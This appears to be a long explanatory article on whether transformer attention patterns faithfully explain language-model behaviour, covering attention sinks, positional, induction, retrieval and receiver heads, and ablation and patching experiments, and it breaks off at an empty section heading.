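# Attention patterns as explanations of language-model behaviour, and the problem of attention that carries little meaning

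## What is an attention pattern, and what does it leave out?

An attention pattern is a table of numbers that a transformer language model computes while it processes a text. Each number measures how strongly the model draws on one piece of the text when processing another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, and suggested that attention might, as a side benefit, make models easier to interpret. Many researchers have since read attention patterns as explanations. If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and a large number links the end of the sentence to "Colosseum", that number looks like the reason for the answer. However, much of the attention in trained models goes to the first piece of the text, to punctuation or to fixed positions, where the attended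 word doesn't explain the model's output.

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special marker. Luger, Kamath and colleagues show in *HeadVis* (2026) that Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model, splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, at the start of every text. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

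*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a running sum, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's own vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Feed-forward (MLP) layers work on each position separately. Only attention layers carry information between positions, so an earlier word can affect a prediction at a later position only through attention. This makes attention patterns worth studying, but it doesn't establish that they are reliable explanations of the model's behaviour.

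### One head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern and output. The first transformer had eight heads in each layer, and Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, has 1,024 across all its layers.

A head begins by multiplying the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices. The results are a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v* for every position. To find how strongly position *i* attends to position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j* and divides by the square root of *d*, the number of coordinates in a key:

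score(*i*, *j*) = *q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*

The division keeps the scores in a workable range. If the coordinates of *q* and *k* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*. With 64 coordinates, a typical undivided score would be about 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large would push softmax, the next step, into a region where the model hardly learns. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so a score can depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on what the positions contain.

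A causal mask then sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that no token can draw on text after it. Softmax turns the remaining scores into attention weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a text consists of a BOS token, "Paris" and "is", and that at "is" a head has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the three positions. These scores are invented, as are the value lengths in this table.

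| Attended token | Score | *e* to the score | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "Paris" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.73 |
| "is" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The head adds up the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "is". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, writes the calculation up to that last multiplication in one line, with *M* for the mask:

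softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d* + *M*) *V*

The attention pattern is the softmax part of this formula. It has one row for each attending token, each row sums to one, and the mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero. The first row is always a 1 followed by zeros, because the first token can attend only to itself.

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. If the BOS token were absent and the other scores stayed the same, the weights on "Paris" and "is" would rise to 0.73 and 0.27. A large weight therefore means only that a position scored higher than the others. The weights must also sum to 1, even when none of the tokens a head can attend to is relevant.

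The last two columns of the table show that the BOS token, which has the largest weight, contributes least because its value vector is so short. Elhage and colleagues observed this in small trained models, where heads sometimes attend to a kind of resting position with a small value vector when no token matches. They therefore preferred to display weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

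### Where a head attends and what it moves

The four matrices of a head work in pairs. The query and key matrices form what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what the head takes from an attended position and what it writes. One can see that the two circuits are separable by running a model twice, saving every attention pattern on the first run and holding those patterns fixed on the second. In the simplified, attention-only models that Elhage and colleagues studied, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens.

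The split can lead to odd errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and in each case this raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. The attention pattern would not reveal these errors, because a reader would see only a sensible link to "keep".

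An attention pattern shows only the result of the QK circuit. It leaves out the OV circuit, so two heads with identical patterns may have quite different effects. Many heads in the one-layer models copy the attended token, but slightly larger models also have heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

The pattern also omits how the QK circuit produced it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prompt that mentions an Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally", and an earlier analysis had traced this answer to attention to the first "Sally". Kamath and colleagues do not consider this a useful explanation, because it leaves open why the model attended to that token rather than another. A multiple-choice question about when the Second World War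 ended is a clearer example. The model answers "B", the letter beside 1945, and attends to the "B" in the question, but this attention does not show how the model distinguished 1945 from the other two dates, which is the part that most needs explaining.

### A position is not its word

In the first layer, the vector at "Paris" is little more than the vector for the word "Paris", so attention to that position is attention to the word. From the second layer on, this is no longer true, because earlier heads have added information from other positions to the vector, and later queries, keys and values are all computed from the sum.

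Output from an earlier layer can change where a later head attends, if it enters through the queries or keys, or what information that head moves, if it enters through the values. For example, one head may attend from every token to the one before it and copy that token's identity into the current position. A later head can then attend to a position because of the token that precedes it. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it, rely on this in the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The previous-token head's attention pattern alone does not show that later heads use its output this way.

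In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how much of the original word survives at its position in BERT, an older twelve-layer model that reads text in both directions. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive each internal vector is to each input token. The median contribution of a token to its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer six and 10.7% at the end. In the last two layers, some other token contributed the most at 30% of positions. But a linear map and a nearest-neighbour search within the sentence still recovered 93% of the tokens from the last layer. So the word at a position can still be identified from its vector even when most of what shaped that vector came from other tokens.

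The internal vector at a token's position can even stop identifying that token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes probes trained to recover the current and neighbouring tokens from internal vectors in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which read from left to right as most current models do. At the last token of a named subject, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes can no longer recover the token itself or the ones before it. Other tokens do not show this effect. The contrast with BERT suggests that a figure measured in one model may not hold in another, but all of these results count against reading a heavy weight as one word attending to another. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) concluded that the mixing of information between tokens makes raw attention weights unreliable as explanations.

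### Looking, intervening and decomposing

Researchers usually inspect a pattern as a heat map, a grid in which a stronger colour marks a larger weight. Such displays are now easy to find. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced interactive pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on the website Neuronpedia. A heat map can suggest what a head does, but researchers have to interfere with the model to find out whether the head matters for an answer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how such interference became a key method for causal claims about transformers.

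Ablation, the bluntest form of intervention, means removing or neutralising an input or a component and recording how the output changes. An attention head's output can be replaced with zeros, its average over many texts, noise, or its output on another text. The choice matters because later layers may never receive a vector of zeros in normal operation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes replacement with outputs from other texts as probably the most principled option, since every replacement is then a value that occurs naturally.

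Activation patching is more selective. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal values. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replace one component's output with its saved value, and check whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". The prompts share their language and form, so any shift must come from parts of the model that deal with the landmark. Patching from the altered prompt (the Louvre) into the original (the Colosseum) tests whether a component is necessary for the original answer. Patching in the reverse direction tests whether the component's original value is sufficient to restore that answer, and the two tests can give different results.

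Neither method gives a clean measure of importance. Some models contain backup heads that do little until another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups make up for about 70% of the lost effect, so an important head can look like a minor one. Patching also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a separate run for every component. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore also presents attribution patching, an approximation that takes less computation.

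Interventions on a whole head still do not reveal what its vectors contain. The individual coordinates of the residual stream are little help, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions that represent a recognisable property of the text, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". To find them, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few features plus a remainder. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) uses a compact notation to describe what heads do to features. A copying head turns a feature X into say(X), which makes the model more likely to output X, and a previous-token head turns X into prev(X), which records that X came just before.

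### Plausible and faithful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's output. They consider a judge who relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge will believe it shows how the model actually reached its prediction.

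Attention heat maps are especially open to this confusion. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation. But the highlighting would not show how the model reached its decisions. Human approval is therefore not a test of faithfulness, and it would be equally wrong to dismiss a heat map because it highlights a comma.

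Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, which can be tested and found wrong. If the claim is right, erasing the highest-ranked tokens should change the output, while erasing the lowest-ranked should leave it much the same. They also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, because any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some input. These tests do not show the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that the available tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

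### Non-semantic attention

Most of the colour in an attention heat map falls on tokens that are little help in finding which words produced an answer. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention fell on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a very large share regardless of their meaning. Of the remainder, roughly half stayed within the nearest 64 tokens, 17.3% went to more distant function words and similar tokens, and 18.4% went to more distant content words. Content words more than 64 tokens away therefore received only about 7% of all attention. Oskin defined sinks broadly, including the first 64 positions of every passage, all newlines and any token with more than 5% of the attention in its passage. The count also covers one fairly small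 model and one kind of text. Even so, a stricter definition would have to reclassify a great deal of attention to change the overall result.

Non-semantic attention is attention that a token receives for reasons other than its meaning. It may or may not be useful. It has three main cases, which look alike on a heat map.

Attention to a sink may contribute almost nothing, as in the BOS row of the table above. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the keys at sink tokens are nearly the same for every prompt, so their high scores depend little on the particular text.

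A token with little meaning of its own may also hold information from elsewhere in the text. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended, with a weight of 0.87, from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in a remark about having a good laugh. The text described a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written features for Zambia at the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. The word "a" alone does not reveal that the head was responding to a mismatch between two countries.

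Other heads attend by position. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) shows heads in Gemma 7B that attend almost entirely from each token to itself, or to the token before it. These heads attend to a word because of its position, even when the word is rich in meaning. In *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) define positional attention precisely, using a test that keeps the attending token fixed and shuffles the contents of the earlier positions. The head acts positionally on that text if the scores stay with the positions, and symbolically if they move with the contents. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can do both at once only if it spreads its attention evenly over those earlier positions. Symbolic attention doesn't always depend on the meaning of the attended word.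 For example, a score that follows the Zambian features at "a" is symbolic because those features are part of the position's contents, but the word "a" doesn't explain the score.

We can infer little about a token's role in attention from its identity alone, as newlines show. In Mistral-7B, Oskin found that the first newline of a passage acts as a sink, with a residual stream vector 712 times as long as the median token's, while later newlines are ordinary. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from one newline to the previous one as part of computing the current line's length.

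## What kinds of pattern do heads show, and how are they found?

Language models have too many attention heads to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore run a model on many texts, score every head on some behaviour, and look closely at the heads with extreme scores. They have found heads that attend to the previous token, to the object of a verb, or to the word that followed the current word's previous occurrence. However, each score detects only the behaviour it measures, and one popular score misses heads that strongly affect a model's answers.

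### Surveying the heads of a model

HeadVis, a tool that Luger and colleagues released at Anthropic in May 2026, opens with a scatter plot of heads. The user chooses the axes, for example layer and a score, and picks a head at the edge of the plot. HeadVis then shows texts on which that head attends strongly. Each token's colour shows the largest attention weight it gives to any token, and pointing at the token shows where its attention goes. Luger and colleagues advise readers to guess where it goes before they point.

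Many of the usual scores are simple averages over texts. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, surveyed all 144 heads of BERT on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. They measured how much attention each head gave on average to the previous token, to the next token and to punctuation. They also measured entropy, which shows how widely a head spreads its attention. For a token with attention weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on, the entropy is

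−(*w*₁ ln *w*₁ + *w*₂ ln *w*₂ + …)

The entropy of a head's attention weights is 0 when one token receives all the attention, and ln *n* when *n* tokens share it equally. Weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have an entropy of 0.83, against a maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. Some heads in BERT's lower layers have such high entropy that they typically give no word more than 10% of their attention, so their output is close to an average over the whole passage.

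A score and a few texts suggest what a head does, and researchers then test the guess on sentences written for the purpose. Luger and colleagues did this with the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attended from "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". Its texts were full of places, people and teams, but the researchers could not see a rule in them. When they typed in a list of countries, "Europe" attended to Zambia, the only one outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own cities.

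The same rule worked less well on ordinary text. Some of the head's texts had nothing to do with places, and others named places from a single region, so there was no odd one out. Luger and colleagues concluded that they had isolated only part of what the head does. HeadVis can also break down an attention score, or the head's output, into contributions from pairs of features, which helps when it is impossible to tell from the attended words what the head is doing.

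### Heads that attend by position

The simplest patterns depend only on the distance between tokens. In BERT, where tokens can also attend to later ones, Clark and colleagues found four heads that gave more than half of their attention to the previous token and five that gave more than half to the next one. On a heat map, such a head produces a diagonal line, which recent papers call a slash.

Rotary position encoding lets many current models produce slashes. It divides each query and key into pairs of coordinates. If we picture each pair as an arrow, the encoding rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. According to *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, the fastest pair normally turns by 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

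The dot product of two arrows depends on their lengths and the angle between them. Suppose that before rotation the query arrow points at angle *a* and the key arrow at angle *b*, both have length 1, and the pair turns by *θ* per token. For a query at position *i* and a key at position *j*, the pair then adds this amount to the score (leaving out the division by √*d*):

cos(*a* − *b* + *θ*(*i* − *j*))

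Only the distance *i* − *j* between the positions matters. One way to build a previous-token head is to give every token the same query and the same key, with the query starting one token's rotation behind the key, so that *a* − *b* = −*θ*. The cosine is then largest at a distance of 1, where the rotation cancels this lag. The table shows this for the fastest pair and for one that turns half as fast.

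| Distance | Pair turning 1 radian per token | Pair turning 0.5 radians per token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the token itself) | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 1 (the previous token) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.42 |
| 3 | −0.42 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.96 | −0.99 | −0.03 |

The fast pair alone would give almost as high a score at a distance of 7, because its arrow has then turned nearly a full circle from its position at the previous token. The slower pair cancels this false match. With only two pairs, another false match would appear at a distance of 14, but a head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs. Longer arrows sharpen the pattern by making the scores larger. If we multiply these scores by 10, softmax gives the previous token more than 300 times the weight of the token on either side of it. The words don't affect the pattern, since every token has the same query and key.

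Trained models seem to use something close to this construction. In Gemma 7B, the heads that attend purely by position rely mostly on the fastest pairs. *Round and Round We Go!* also proves that a head without position encoding cannot learn a previous-token pattern, because it cannot tell repeated tokens apart. The slow pairs rotate very little across a few hundred tokens, so they are better suited to matching content at any distance, and they account for most of the length of Gemma's query and key vectors. Some heads combine position and content. In one Gemma head, a token attends to the token before it if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token.

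Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, tested three models. For each head and each distance, they averaged the weight that each token gives to the token that distance back, using 500 long texts and leaving out the first four positions, which attract unusually large weights. All three models had heads with an average weight above 0.1 at some distance below 5. On texts made of random tokens, most of these heads kept more than half of their original average, and many had a higher average than before. Before rotation, the queries, the keys or both also pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, as in the worked example.

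A threshold of 0.1 is low, because a head can pass it while placing 90% of its attention elsewhere. *WavePrune* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which nearly every token must give almost all its attention to the token at the chosen distance. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) proves that scores stay roughly constant along a diagonal even if queries and keys change slightly from one token to the next. A slash may therefore appear in a head whose queries and keys carry some information about the text.

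### Heads that track grammar

Many heads attend to neighbouring words, so a head may seem to track grammar when it only tracks distance. For example, an adjective usually comes right before its noun. Clark and colleagues took the word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and checked the predictions against grammatical relations that linguists had marked in *Wall Street Journal* articles. To control for distance, they compared the results with those of the best fixed-distance rule, such as "always choose the word two places to the left".

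| Relation | Best head in BERT | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noun and its determiner ("the", "a") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Verb and its subject | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun and another noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The first two results are impressive because nobody trained BERT to parse sentences. For nouns that modify nouns, though, the head does no better than counting a fixed number of words. No single head covers grammar as a whole, and the information is spread over many heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads and word vectors, it found the right grammatical link for 77% of words. Another head often connected mentions of the same person or thing, choosing a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, close to the 69% achieved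 by hand-written rules.

Much of these heads' attention goes to separators, the markers that follow each of the two paragraphs in BERT's input. In layers 6 to 10, separators receive more than half of all attention, while an average token that occurs twice in the same input would receive about one sixty-fourth. In the head that links objects to their verbs, most words that are not nouns attend to a separator. Clark and colleagues suggested that tokens attend to a separator by default when the head's function does not apply to them. They doubted that separators collect information about the passage, because separators attend almost entirely to themselves and each other. Gradients also indicated that, from layer 5 onwards, small changes in attention to separators hardly affect BERT's output.

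A head that tracks grammar accurately may still be unimportant to the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) examined this in translation models with 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The researchers called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time, and syntactic if it beat a fixed-distance rule at identifying a grammatical relation by at least 10%. They then multiplied each head's output by an adjustable gate and trained the model further, with a penalty for every gate that stayed open.

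Removing 38 of an English–Russian model's encoder heads in this way lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, by only 0.15 points from about 30. A model for film subtitles lost 0.25 points when only four encoder heads were left. Positional and syntactic heads were removed last, which is better evidence of their importance than their patterns alone. However, the training let the remaining heads take on other functions, and some positional heads began to track grammar as well. Models trained from the start with so few heads also translated worse than the pruned ones, so the removed heads had been useful during training. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) cites more recent evidence that a head's effect depends on the context and on other heads.

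Voita and colleagues also measured each head's confidence by averaging its largest weight for each token. Confident heads were usually important, but the most important head in the first layer had low confidence, so choosing heads by confidence would have missed it. This head pointed to the rarest words in a sentence. In the subtitle model, its target was the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained an uncommon token.

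### Induction heads

Induction heads complete repeated sequences. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied them in 34 models, using the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* as one example. When the text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and reaches "Mrs" again, an induction head helps predict "D", the first of the surname's several tokens.

The process needs two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from "D" to the first "Mrs" and writes into the residual stream at "D" that the preceding token was "Mrs". In the later layer, the induction head's key at "D" carries this information, and its query at the second "Mrs" carries the identity of the current token. The query and key match, so the attention score is high and the second "Mrs" attends to "D". The induction head's OV circuit then copies the attended token,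 which makes "D" more likely to come next.

Induction heads don't depend on which words are involved, so Olsson and colleagues could define them by their behaviour on random tokens. They gave each model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. In an induction head, each token in the copy attends to the token that followed it in the original, and the head's output makes the attended token more likely. HeadVis measures the attention half of this definition on ordinary text. Its induction score is a head's average attention weight on token pairs where literal copying would apply. The score is less useful for heads that match loosely, such as one that matches rhyming sounds and attends to line breaks.

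Induction heads also make predictable mistakes. Once they form, a model gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in the paragraph, because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

In Olsson and colleagues' models, induction heads appeared suddenly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, an ability known as in-context learning. Models with one layer showed neither change, as expected if the mechanism needs two layers. One-layer models improved too when Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues later showed for a simplified task that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the text's length (*On the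 Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

It is less certain how much in-context learning depends on induction heads. Ablating these heads removed nearly all of it in small models that had only attention layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, and the fact that induction heads and in-context learning appear together in training doesn't show that one causes the other. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) provides ablations for models somewhat larger than the attention-only ones. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters also did much worse but stayed above chance. These ablations replaced the heads' outputs with zeros, which may itself do some damage, but this is unlikely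 to explain the whole drop because removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

Some induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One attends from a word in a translated sentence to the word in the original that should be translated next. On random tokens, its attention fits the induction pattern better than the attention of a head that copies literally (0.85 against 0.75), but it scores only 0.20 on copying the attended token, while the literal copying head scores 0.89. The same pattern can also come from a different mechanism. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs that an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of a word and copies its position, and that the induction head then attends to the token after that position.

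### Retrieval heads

Induction heads find text that continues a repeated sequence. In long documents, a model must also find text that answers a question. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads responsible by hiding a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text. One needle said that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that receive the head's largest attention weight at the moment the model repeats them.

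Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1 in the models that Wu and colleagues tested. Later versions of a model largely kept the original's retrieval heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's result on the test fell below 50 out of 100, while disabling random heads did far less harm. The models still produced fluent text, but with made-up content, such as a recommendation to visit the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference when Mistral-7B answered questions directly, but considerably worsened its results when it wrote out its reasoning first and had to refer back to the question.

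*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which tries to improve models by training their retrieval heads, still relies on the same score. The score works when the answer copies the attended text, but many answers do not. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives the example of a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" and makes the answer "Yuki" more likely. The score does not count this as retrieval because the attended and generated tokens differ.

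Their alternative measures what a head writes. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final residual stream and a vector **u** that belongs to that token. If a head gives position *j* the weight *wⱼ*, and *vⱼ* is the value vector there, the head's direct contribution to the correct token from that position is

*wⱼ* × (**u** · *W*ₒ*vⱼ*)

where *W*ₒ is the head's output matrix. Gema and colleagues add up the contributions from the needle and subtract those from an average stretch of the remaining text of the same length. In their illustration, a head with a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" contributes almost nothing to "Yuki", while a head with a weight of 0.08 contributes 1.3.

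They then tested the scores by ablation, using questions whose answers do not repeat the wording of the needle. They fixed each chosen head's query at its average, so the head could no longer adapt its attention to the current token. The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, measured as overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

| Heads ablated | Score on the questions |
|---|---|
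| None | 0.401 |
| 50 with the highest retrieval scores on literal questions | 0.292 |
| 50 with the highest retrieval scores on non-literal questions | 0.337 |
| 50 with the most extra attention to the needle | 0.148 |
| 50 with the highest logit-contribution scores | 0.000 |

Ablating random heads never brought the score below 0.358. The method in the fourth row uses only attention weights. It compares attention to the needle with attention elsewhere and ignores whether the attended token matches the answer. It finds heads that matter much more than those the retrieval score finds, so the retrieval score's matching rule accounts for much of the problem. Taking the OV circuit into account helps further in Qwen3-8B but not in every model. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating the 20 heads chosen by attention alone left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the heads chosen by logit contribution.

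Gema and colleagues' method selects heads that promote the right answer and then shows that the model answers less well without them, which could seem circular. They therefore also ablated heads that promote the answer just as strongly, but mainly from text outside the needle, and this had almost no effect. Ablating the selected heads also left arithmetic and the recall of known facts intact, so the model does not need these heads for every task.

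The older retrieval score is still useful. On questions that require facts from several paragraphs, ablating the heads with high retrieval scores reduced performance in the Gemma and OLMo models more than ablating those chosen by the new score, perhaps because such questions involve both copying and inference. The heads chosen by the new score matter mainly as a group. When Gema and colleagues patched heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B, only two of the ten most important heads were among the top ten by logit contribution.

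### Receiver heads in reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, which makes a heat map of individual tokens unreadable. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore analysed attention between sentences. They studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 on 20 solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The solutions averaged about 144 sentences. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between the tokens of each pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later.

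In most heads this attention was spread fairly evenly, but in some a few sentences received far more than the rest. Bogdan and colleagues called these receiver heads and identified them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the others. Heads that stood out on half of the problems tended to stand out on the other half (a correlation of 0.67). The 16 most selective heads also tended to favour the same sentences (0.60), but randomly chosen heads agreed fairly well too (0.45).

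Most of the sentences that received heavy attention from receiver heads set out a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. Sentences that carried out calculations received little. This suggests that plans and changes of direction shape the rest of a solution more than individual calculations do. Bogdan and colleagues compared this pattern with a measure that does not use attention. They generated the solution 100 times from a given sentence onwards, and 100 times with that sentence replaced, to see how much the later text changed. Planning sentences and expressions of doubt were important by this measure too.

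The agreement was much weaker for individual sentences, where the correlation between the attention a sentence received from receiver heads and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22. Ablating receiver heads reduced the model's accuracy more than ablating random heads, so the heads do matter. But a sentence that receives unusually high attention from them is only slightly more likely than others to have changed what the model wrote next.

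## Does changing the attention change the answer?

If an attention pattern explains a model's answer, replacing it with a very different pattern should change the answer. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and a heat map shows most of its attention on the word "waste". If the model would give the same answer with its attention on "was", the heat map does not show what the answer depended on. In 2019 three pairs of researchers tested this idea on small text classifiers. They disagreed about the results, partly because they had different views of what an explanation has to do. Recent experiments on language models suggest that attention can shift without improving the answer, although changing a few well-chosen heads can affect the answer.

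### Replacing the attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent classifiers, which differ from transformers in an important way. A recurrent network first reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each position, so the vectors already mix information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives the positions weights *α*₁, *α*₂ and so on, and the model computes its answer from the weighted sum of the vectors *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on. For a question with two possible answers, the calculation is

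prediction = σ(**θ** · (*α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + …))

where **θ** is a learned vector and σ turns the result into a probability. Jain and Wallace trained such models to judge film reviews, sort news articles by topic, recognise diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answer questions about short texts, among other tasks.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and the change in output after removing the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and 0 if they agree on half of the pairs. On IMDB film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs. On posts about baseball and hockey, it was only about 0.1.

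Attention matched gradients much better in a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer, with a τ of about 0.65 on both datasets. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network, which mixes information between words before the model attends to them. Gradients are not a perfect standard, and a large number of irrelevant words could make any two rankings disagree. But gradients and word removal agreed better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, so noise alone is unlikely to explain attention's disagreement with them.

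Jain and Wallace then shuffled each text's attention weights at random 100 times, left the rest of the model alone, and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often tiny, even for texts in which one word had received most of the attention. For example, the model gave a negative review that called a film a waste of time a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006.

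Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial attention, a pattern as different as possible from the original that keeps the prediction within 0.01 of its original value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical patterns and 0.69 for patterns that put all their weight on different words. Swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 between two words gives a divergence of 0.37. For many texts, the search found patterns with a divergence close to the maximum. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed at 0.01. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction.

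Diabetes was an exception. When the model recognised it in a discharge summary, moving the model's attention usually changed the answer. A few words in these summaries probably indicate the disease almost by themselves, so the model had no good substitute for them.

The formula helps to explain why the weights were so easy to replace elsewhere. An average IMDB review had 179 tokens, each with a weight, but the model reduced them all to one number. Replacement weights have to sum to 1 and produce the same number, which leaves 177 independent ways to vary them. If the recurrent network has also spread information about the reviewer's disapproval across all the positions, the hidden state at "was" may hold much of the information that came from "waste". **θ** · *h* is then about the same at every position, and any set of weights gives nearly the same prediction.

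### Erasing what the model attended to

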